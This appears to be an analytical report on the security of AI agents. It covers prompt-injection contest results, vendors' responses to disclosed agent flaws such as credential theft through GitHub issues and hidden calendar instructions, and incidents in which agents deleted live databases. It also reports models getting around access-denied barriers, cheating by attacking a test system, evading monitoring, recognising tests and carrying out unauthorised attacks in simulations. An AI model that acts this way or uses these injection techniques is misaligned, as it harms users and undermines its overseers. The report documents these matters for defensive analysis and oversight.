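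Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a newer contest, which ended on 27 November 2026 and in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a model. Of these attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and about three quarters of the participants never broke any model. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. All the models were in the same contest, so this ranking is more meaningful than one assembled from company reports. However, Gray Swan's contests include jailbreaks as well as injections, so 2.8% is not an injection rate.

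PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only benchmark known to have attacked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon successfully. It tests attacks on agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from finding attacks that others miss. Still, its claim suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon's clean record elsewhere depended partly on which attacks people had tried.

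### What a low rate means over many exposures

As with repeated injected emails, even a low success rate adds up over many attacks. If each of *n* hostile messages independently has probability *p* of hijacking an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attack that works 8% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries, but its 8% success rate is still far below the 50% that OpenAI's bounty rules require.

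The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Published tests with several attempts show how inaccurate this assumption is. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
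|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks work 5% of the time in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a randomly chosen scenario is about 20%, compared with 63% if every scenario had the average rate. In each of the vulnerable scenarios, at least one attack would almost certainly have succeeded by then, so an agent used there would be much less safe than the average suggests.

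Other departures from independence make the risk worse. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so the tenth message may be much better than the first. They can also send one successful message to many people. Suppose 100 users each face a 1% risk. If their risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one user loses data, and usually only one or two do. If they all use the same model and the attack works either on everyone or on no one, there is only a 1% chance of any loss, but all 100 users lose data when it happens. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but a company that can survive one leak and not 100 at once may find the second case harder to accept.

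The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. The 0.41% quoted for Fable 5 came from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the average success rate per attempt, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more secure.

These numbers do not measure an ordinary user's risk over a year, which also depends on how many hostile messages reach the agent. The companies' test results do not include that figure. Most web pages and emails contain no attack, so multiplying a laboratory rate by the number of pages an agent reads will greatly overestimate the danger. However, someone an attacker has singled out may face hundreds of attempts.

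### No published limit for release

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved security problem. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published that December, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Astra's results are much better than those of the models OpenAI had then, but they don't contradict that statement, which would lead one to expect a lower rate.

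If some attacks will always succeed, a company has to decide how many it will accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published such a limit. The formal thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, concern what a model can do. For example, Astra reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's report on Astra's tests does not give a success rate for injection attacks that would trigger a similar requirement.

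A worse test result does not always stop a release either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it saw regressions in those models' jailbreak resistance. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, then released them. This was a reasonable response, but outsiders cannot tell from it how large a regression would have delayed the release.

Anthropic's rollout of Claude for Chrome is the closest example of a visible limit on the risk a company will accept. Anthropic restricted the agent to a small trial when 11.2% of attacks succeeded and widened access when the rate was about 1%. The two figures came from different tests, and the company did not commit to doing the same for future releases.

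A company could meet a fixed limit by choosing easier attacks, and a limit based on last year's attacks might become meaningless. A limit on an outside test, with the number of attempts and the safeguards stated, would avoid much of this problem. Gray Swan's test of Astra already has most of these features. OpenAI could say in advance what result on such a test would lead it to delay a release, even if it had to update the test every year.

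### Harm without an attacker

System cards now also report what agents do wrong when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Astra caused an unintended harmful outcome in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

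By default, OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The policy helped the older model much more than the newer one.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
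| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Confirmations did not reduce Astra's data leaks in this test. An agent can ask for approval only when it recognises that an action needs it, so Astra may have leaked data without recognising that it needed approval. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so Astra will probably leak data in far fewer than 4.5% of ordinary tasks. The figures still show which mistakes confirmations, the safeguard that most users rely on, don't prevent.

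Some failures go beyond carelessness. In OpenAI's September test of whether models respect restrictions, Astra met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and looked for another way to complete the task in 19% of runs. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the controls that might have blocked the attempts. A model that does this could do more damage with access to important systems, a possibility the companies' formal risk reports cover.

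### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer than a system card to a formal risk acceptance. One part assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic presents the assessment as a chain of claims:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting without being detected.
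- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations, and that nobody has noticed, is also low.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in particular situations.
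- Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has general misalignment that nobody has noticed.

Anthropic also claims that it has considered the right threats and that the risk from somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. It lists ways it could be wrong. Models may be better at acting undetected and may recognise tests more often than it believes. Their abilities may change suddenly as they grow, and some harmful behaviour may appear only in situations that its tests did not cover.

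The report focuses more on Anthropic's own use of its models than on customers' use, where it describes catastrophic harm as less likely. Its argument barely addresses the risk that a customer's agent will send a private file to the wrong person. Terms of service and product warnings cover that risk instead.

Anthropic has raised its estimate of alignment risk. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 repeated an earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk. By 1 September, after disclosing incidents involving its models, Anthropic had changed "very low" to "low". It kept "low" for Opus 5.5 later that month. These summaries do not give a probability for either term, so the size of the change is unclear. Anthropic released both models despite the new assessment.

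METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

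METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. These led it to think that the company's monitoring, a safeguard that matters to Anthropic's argument, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The disagreement about why the risk is low affects whether the conclusion will apply to later models. It might still hold for the next model if the risk is low because training has given the models good aims, but it will stop holding as models improve if the reason is that they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's agreement applied to the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has released several since.

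Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gave the final decision on deployment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic changed the governance and review of its risk reports in August 2026, so the current arrangement may differ. The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which can point out errors but is hardly independent. METR can publish its disagreement, but its review appeared after Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were in use, so it was not a condition for release.

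### OpenAI's training pauses and safety cases

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026 because of risks from its own models. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

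The second pause was broader. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. In standard risk-management terms, the company first avoided the risk by stopping the activity, then reduced it with a stricter limit.

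The same account introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it moves from staff to the public. The first review matters because a model used inside the company can reach code and systems that customers' agents cannot. Unlike an attack success rate, which readers must judge for themselves, a safety case must include a conclusion that reviewers can dispute.

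Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Unless the new reviews have changed this, the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable also run the company that benefits from the release.

OpenAI argued that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking challenges and a chance to cheat by attacking part of the test system. Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. It released Astra while disclosing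 that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when instructed to.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result when it tested Astra before release. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated security exercises in which the model was allowed to attack only certain targets. Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity, including against software that other people would install, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute turned off the filters meant to block such activity so that it could see what the model would attempt. The result therefore doesn't show how often the released product would do this, but it does contradict any general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than earlier models.

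The two sets of tests used different situations, and a model may behave well in one and badly in the other. Models that recognise a test may also behave better than they would in real use. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, though the two scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

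## Reported flaws that vendors declined, fixed quietly or fixed in public

Researchers have hijacked agents from Anthropic, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and reported the attacks to the companies. The responses up to August 2026 ranged from declining to change anything to redesigning a product and publishing an advisory, a notice that tells users about a flaw and which version fixes it. Vendors seemed more likely to fix a flaw if the attack got past a limit they had promised to enforce. This predicts their responses somewhat better than whether the flaw was in a specific piece of code or followed from the product's design. In many cases vendors fixed code flaws and declined design flaws, but Google changed a risky default even though this broke some customers' workflows, and GitHub paid for a report of a flaw that it called an architectural limitation.

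| Case | Reported | Vendor's response | CVSS score and who set it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop Extensions | By February 2026 | Declined | 10.0, the finder | Not stated |
| MCP's local transport | By April 2026 | Declined | Separate ratings for affected products | Not stated |
| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | Blocked one command, no advisory | 9.4, Anthropic | $100 |
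| Gemini CLI Action | Not stated | Added instructions for the model, no advisory | Not stated | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Not stated | Closed the report, reopened it, paid in March 2026, no advisory | Not stated | $500 |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | January 2026 | Fixed the main flaw within four days | 7.8, Anthropic | $4,800 |
| Antigravity, startup backdoor | 19 November 2025 | Closed the report after two days, then reopened it | Not stated | Google initially thought it did not qualify |
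| Antigravity, Secure Mode bypass | 6 January 2026 | Patched it on 28 February 2026 | Not stated | Paid, amount not stated |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Fixed it by June 2025, CVE record | 9.3, Microsoft | Not stated |
| Claude Code, download counters | By June 2026 | Fixed it by 13 June 2026, CVE record | 6.0, in a record issued through GitHub | Not stated |
| Gemini CLI, folder trust | By April 2026 | Fixed it in April 2026, CVE record in June | 10.0, Google | Not stated |
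| Codex, shared workspace | By July 2026 | Changed OpenAI's own workflow | Not stated | Not stated |

### Claude Desktop Extensions

Claude Desktop Extensions, the add-ons involved in the calendar attack mentioned earlier, use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Unlike Chrome extensions, they run outside a sandbox, with full access to the computer.

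LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which a user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to download a program and run it, and Claude did both. This is remote code execution, in which an outsider can run programs on the victim's machine.

LayerX's own researcher, Roy Paz, gave the flaw its score of 10.0, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks it intends the product to withstand. It described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose which programs to connect and what those programs may do. A spokesperson told the magazine that the victim must have installed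 the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts".

LayerX called the attack "zero-click" and wrote that it needed no confirmation. Both accounts could be accurate, because a user who had turned off confirmation prompts earlier would not see one during the attack. The accounts differ on how many people are exposed. LayerX counted more than 10,000 active users, but the attack works only on those who have connected a calendar, have an extension that can run commands and have allowed that extension to act without asking. That group is probably much smaller.

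LayerX also argued that calendar data should never reach a program with such powers unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once. Someone who lets a command tool run without approval prompts has given broad consent, but they may have been thinking of their own requests, not instructions in a stranger's invitation.

### Command execution in MCP

Two months later, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described what the security company considers a critical flaw in MCP itself. MCP's stdio transport connects an application to a tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent, on the same computer. To start the server, the application passes a command to MCP's official software library, which runs it.

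In its technical account, OX Security showed that the library runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the library returns an error, but only after running it. This is harmless when the application's developer wrote the command, but an application that lets strangers supply it gives them control of the machine.

OX ran commands on six live platforms. One of them, Letta AI, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its server accepted a local connection when OX edited the request. OX also found more than 915 copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, open to the internet. It reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

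OX listed ten affected products with CVE numbers. Three had patches and one had a new warning. For the other six, OX recorded only that it had reported the flaw. The list is slightly unreliable, since two products share a CVE number.

OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the library. It suggested that developers could define the permitted commands in advance, or at least set a flag to acknowledge that the application would run arbitrary commands. Anthropic declined. According to OX, the only source for its reasons, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", considered the design a secure default and left developers to check input.

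The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project states in its security policy that the library doesn't protect an application from a malicious local server, because running the server already lets it execute code. The policy adds that the transport "is not a sandbox". It excludes reports in which one side can only crash or disrupt the other, but sandbox escapes remain in scope. OX's complaint concerns a different case, in which applications pass a stranger's command to the library. The project also lists process isolation for local servers as a topic for one of its working groups, so it may still revise the design.

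### Whose job is it to secure a local tool?

Anthropic declined both reports and argues that a local tool needs to be able to start programs and open files on the user's computer. Without those abilities, a coding assistant would be useless to most developers, and the user decides whether to install it. Anthropic recommends the same caution with tool servers as with any third-party software. It could also argue that MCP's library has no way to check whether a command came from a developer or a stranger.

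The comparison with ordinary software does not fit the calendar attack well, because neither of the installed tools was malicious. One read the calendar and the other ran a command, as their makers intended. The attacker had sent the user an invitation, so choosing trustworthy software would not have protected the user. Paz argued for a "shared responsibility" model that specifies who secures each layer of an AI tool.

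OX's best argument for changing the MCP library is that the change would reach every application that updates it. OX instead had to make more than 30 separate disclosures, and many of the products remained unpatched. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* accused Anthropic of a double standard for offering to find flaws in other companies' code while treating command execution in its own protocol as expected.

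OX's evidence also shows the limits of its proposals. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain commands, but OX got past the restriction in one step by using an option of a permitted program. A short list of permitted programs in MCP's library could have the same weakness. A list of complete commands would be safer, although it would stop users from adding tools the developer had not foreseen. The warning flag would not block any commands, but developers would at least know what they were allowing.

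Anthropic does fix the flaw when its own products start a tool server that nobody chose. Tenable (2026) found that the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude automatically on software projects, trusted tool settings in proposed code changes. An outsider could submit a change with a malicious settings file, and the action would run the attacker's command once an authorised user triggered it. Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026 and rated it Medium. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.78.

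Anthropic took a similar approach to the flaws demonstrated in *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), which could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands when a developer opened an untrusted project. The flaws received two CVE records. Here too, the developer had installed a local tool, but the attacker's settings took effect without the developer's informed approval.

### Comment and Control

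GitHub Actions runs automated tasks when something happens in a software project, such as a stranger opening an issue (a bug report or request). Some projects use it to run AI agents that review code or sort issues. The researcher Aonan Guan found that text in issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) could make three such agents reveal the project's credentials. Guan studied two of the agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control" because both the instructions and the stolen data travelled through GitHub.

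Guan reported the attack on Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks pull requests for security flaws, in October 2025. Anthropic paid $100 in November and raised the attack's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic also blocked one command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan quoted Anthropic's explanation that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" in an account of 15 April 2026, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026).

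That is an odd limitation for a tool meant to read code submitted by strangers. GitHub's default settings reduce the danger by withholding credentials from tasks that outsiders' pull requests trigger, but projects that have changed those settings are exposed. Guan argued that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a review needs, since other commands could retrieve the same information. He did not attempt a full attack after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

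Google paid $1,337 for the attack on its Gemini CLI Action. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding instructions to the model's prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged. If so, Google made the attack less likely to work without changing what a successful attack could do.

The Copilot attack had to overcome more defences. GitHub hid credentials from the commands the agent ran, scanned code for credentials before upload and used a firewall to restrict the agent's network connections. Guan recovered the credentials from another running program, disguised them from the scanner and sent them out through GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. A victim also had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the malicious text in the issue was invisible on the page.

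GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue and saying it couldn't reproduce the result. Guan then sent evidence that Copilot's code contained a filter meant to keep credentials from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. According to Guan, GitHub called the weakness a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

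The Next Web reported that none of the three companies issued a CVE record or an advisory for Guan's findings. Security scanners therefore had no entry to match, and developers who stayed on an old version might never learn of the flaw. The lack of notice matters most for the Claude tool, because Anthropic had rated the problem critical five months before Guan's account appeared.

Anthropic placed more value on a report of another attack on a GitHub tool. In January 2026, RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported that a single GitHub issue could make the Claude Code GitHub Action reveal credentials that gave an attacker write access to a project. Anthropic's own project for the action used the same vulnerable setup. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* explained that an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached thousands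 of projects that rely on it.

Anthropic fixed the core flaw within four days and added further protections during the spring, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 for the flaw, which it scored 7.8, even though it had paid Guan $100 for one it scored 9.4. Part of the reason may be that RyotaK had bypassed an existing safeguard in a widely used product, whereas Anthropic had told Guan that the review tool wasn't built to resist prompt injection.

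In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the Claude Code GitHub Action could also expose credentials when it processed untrusted text from GitHub. Neither this finding nor RyotaK's received a CVE record, according to trackr.live's blog post *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*. Microsoft reported this flaw, but it also owns GitHub, which received Guan's report on Copilot.

### Antigravity's list of known issues

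Google released its coding tool Antigravity on 18 November 2025. The next day, Adam Swanda reported that text on a web page could impersonate privileged messages from Antigravity and make the agent use its tools. Google replied within a day that this was intended behaviour and referred him to a list of known issues. According to Swanda's post in the AI Incident Database, the list described data theft through indirect prompt injection, which he considered a somewhat different problem.

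The security company Mindgard also reported a flaw on 19 November. Its *Forced Descent* (2025) describes how instructions in a project could make the agent change Antigravity's global settings so that an attacker's command ran every time the program started. Reinstalling Antigravity did not remove the command. The attack worked even when the user had turned off automatic commands and barred the agent from files outside the project.

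Google closed the report on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and told Mindgard that it already knew about the issue. A second entry in Google's list of known issues covered injected text that made the agent run commands, but only when automatic commands were on. In that entry, Google asked researchers to file a report if the setting was off, as it was in Mindgard's test. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report that day.

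On 25 November, Google widened the list's description of data theft without telling Mindgard, which published its findings the same day. Google then replied that it had asked the product team to decide whether a fix was needed, although its first impression was that the flaw didn't merit a reward. Mindgard's article still describes the flaw as "deliberately unmitigated", which fits Google's first response better than its later one.

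Antigravity asked users whether they trusted a project, but its agent would not work unless they answered yes. A user who declined would have had a code editor without the AI features they had installed it for, which weakens the argument that users knowingly accept the risk.

Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind the later attack on Claude Code's auto mode, reported more Antigravity problems in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. In May 2025, he had reported some of the same data leaks to Windsurf, another coding tool, whose code Google licensed for about $2.4 billion. He guessed that Antigravity's launch had caught Google's security team off guard. Google also said in its list of issues that the team was working on fixes, so listing an issue did not necessarily mean accepting the risk permanently.

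Pillar Security later found that an attacker could run code despite Antigravity's Secure Mode, which runs commands in a sandbox, limits network access and keeps the agent from writing outside the project. A file-search tool ran before these protections took effect. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026. Google patched it 53 days later and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*.

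Google's response had become more accommodating, but this doesn't prove its policy had changed. Pillar's attack defeated a mode that Google offered specifically for protection. Even in November, Google used its list to invite reports of commands that ran against the user's settings. Mindgard's report seems to have met that condition too, so Google's closing it at first looks more like a sorting mistake than a considered decision about risk.

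### Fixes with public records

Microsoft handled EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, much as companies handle ordinary security flaws. Aim Labs, a security research team, reported in January 2025 that an outsider's email could make Copilot leak a user's private data. The user didn't have to open the email, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering a later question and follow the instructions in it.

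Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In June 2025 it published the flaw as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3, and said it knew of no affected customers. The fix closed the route that Aim Labs had found but did not remove the underlying weakness. Copilot still reads email from strangers because users want it to.

Elad Meged of Novee Security discussed three more public fixes in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He had attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own GitHub projects, with default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame a customer's configuration.

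Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each new one after Anthropic had patched the last. The third used Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which Claude Code could visit without asking permission. An attacker could make Claude request particular files there and then read the stolen information from the site's public download counts. The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2026-54316, a medium score of 6.0, although Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes the talk's findings as critical.

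Anthropic published its advisory on 13 June 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*, and the CVE record followed ten days later. In the advisory text reproduced by GitLab, Anthropic told users with automatic updates that they already had the fix. The CVE record covers only the Hugging Face route, so a count of CVE records would include only one of the three flaws Meged found.

Google made a larger change to Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. When the agent ran unattended, it automatically trusted the settings in any project it opened, including settings that a stranger had submitted. In its least restrictive mode, it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. Google announced fixes for both behaviours in its advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), and warned that some automated workflows would stop working until their owners changed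 them.

The advisory gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, as did Google's CVE record two months later (CVE Program, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows*, 2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists 7.8 under an older version of the scoring system. The advisory came nine days after Guan published about the same GitHub action, but it credited other researchers, so the timing may be a coincidence.

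OpenAI's flaw was in an automated workflow that ran Codex twice in the same working folder. An attacker could use the first run to leave instructions in a file that the second, more powerful run trusted. OpenAI separated the two stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted input. Underhill warned that other organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable, so OpenAI's customers may need to fix their own.

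### When vendors treat the same weakness differently

The flaws that vendors fixed fastest were often narrow. During his "Month of AI Bugs" in August 2025, Rehberger published flaws in coding agents. One let an attacker leak data from Claude Code through network commands that the agent ran without asking for approval. Anthropic quickly fixed it by removing the commands from the pre-approved list, according to a summary on daily.dev. Pillar's attack on Antigravity and Meged's use of Hugging Face also had identifiable causes that an engineer could correct. By contrast, the two flaws that vendors refused outright to fix, in Claude Desktop Extensions and MCP, concerned how whole systems work.

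Gemini CLI is the clearest exception to this pattern. It trusted a project's settings automatically, a design choice that made unattended use convenient, but Google reversed that choice despite the disruption. Mindgard's report describes the opposite exception. A setting failed to keep the agent out of forbidden files, which looks like an ordinary bug, but Google first called the behaviour intended.

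Copilot and Gemini CLI both hid credentials from the commands their agents ran but left them readable in another running program. GitHub called this weakness an architectural limitation and paid $500. Google gave an attack that used it a severity score of 10.0 and redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. The comparison is inexact because Google's advisory also covers other steps in the attack.

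Ari Marzouk's "IDEsaster" research, published in December 2025, provides a similar comparison across more vendors. Marzouk reported more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, 24 of which received CVE numbers. Many of the attacks misused ordinary features of code editors. For example, an editor may fetch a web address named in a settings file, so a hijacked agent can leak stolen data by writing it into the address. Cursor's version of this flaw received a CVE record, while Anthropic responded to the version in Claude Code with a security warning.

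Most of these flaws can be described as either bugs or intended behavior, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Someone at Anthropic decided that Claude Code could visit all of Hugging Face without asking permission. The company might have called this intended, but it published a fix. Vendors can also treat one design problem as many small bugs and fix each without changing the design, as Anthropic did when it blocked the single command Guan had used.

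The limits a vendor has promised to enforce explain more of the decisions. Vendors promised that Secure Mode would contain commands, that Gemini CLI's list would restrict them, and that Claude Code's permission system would ask before visiting sites outside its approved list. They fixed the flaws that let attacks break these promises. By contrast, the MCP project states that its local transport is not a sandbox, and Anthropic says that users of Claude Desktop Extensions had waived the prompts. Anthropic likewise called Claude Code's auto mode a convenience feature when it answered a report of an attack on it.

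Copilot also only partly fits this explanation. GitHub had built a filter to hide credentials, but when Guan got past it, GitHub treated the result as a limitation. If the explanation is right, vendors have an incentive to promise less, because they then have fewer flaws to fix. A customer who compares two agents by their records of fixed flaws may prefer the one whose vendor promised less.

Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read private email and documents. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. This flaw may be hard to classify, because Claude's extension made a specific, fixable error in not checking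 whether the click was genuine, but the victim had also chosen to install the other extension.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes attacks on Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review. The attacker spreads instructions through a software library's source code and waits for someone to ask the agent to check that library for security problems. The attacks work without add-ons or unusual settings. A vendor could hardly say the user should have avoided untrusted code, because the task is to examine it.

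### Why public disputes are a biased sample

These cases can't show how often vendors decline reports. A researcher whose report is accepted usually waits for a fix and may never publish, while one whose report is rejected is free to publish and has a reason to. Swanda said he was sharing his Antigravity finding because Google already knew about it and had put it out of scope. Anthropic paid Guan in November 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until the following April.

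Many of those who found the flaws also sell security products. OX added detection of the MCP problem to its own platform, and Mindgard credited its technology with finding the Antigravity flaw. Their technical demonstrations can still be sound, and several led vendors to issue fixes, but their severity ratings and counts of exposed users deserve more caution. For example, OX said its attack on Windsurf needed no user interaction, although its own account begins with the victim visiting the attacker's website and copying a prompt.

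Anthropic appears in more of these cases than any other company. This could mean that its products have more flaws, but Claude Code is also a popular target, and companies that publish more advisories have more of their flaws counted. Quiet fixes, by contrast, can go uncounted. LayerX described the calendar flaw as unfixed in February 2026, and if Anthropic has since changed the extensions without an advisory, there may be no public record of the change.

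## Incidents in which deployed agents caused damage

Deployed agents have deleted companies' live databases, exposed a publishing credential to an attacker and sent cryptocurrency to a thief. Three of the six incidents below were accidents and three were attacks. Afterwards, most companies changed the systems around the model by narrowing permissions, requiring a second approval or making deletions reversible. These changes limit the damage from a mistake but do little to make mistakes rarer. Two of the attacks led to security advisories. The accidents became public mainly through complaints on X and press reports, because bug bounties and CVE records are not designed for cases where an agent damages its own user's work.

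| Incident | Access involved | Result | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 (accident) | A customer's live database | Deleted data, later recovered | Product flaw |
| Amazon Q Developer, July 2025 (attack) | A GitHub token with too many permissions | A released version with a destructive prompt that failed to run | Badly scoped token |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 (accident) | The permissions of the engineer using it | A 13-hour outage of one service, according to press reports | User error |
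| Cline, February 2026 (attack) | An agent that could run commands, open to any GitHub user | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads | Compromised publishing token |
| PocketOS, April 2026 (accident) | A token for the company's whole hosting account | Deleted data, later recovered, and about 30 hours of disruption | From the host: immediate deletion, a broad token and an agent that misread its task |
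| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 (attack) | A wallet controlled through Grok's X account | About $150,000 in stolen tokens, of which about 80% came back | The wallet's link to Grok's account |

### Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, during his 12-day experiment with the agent. The database held his application's live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze before the deletion, which meant the agent should change nothing. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, with nothing outside the model to enforce it.

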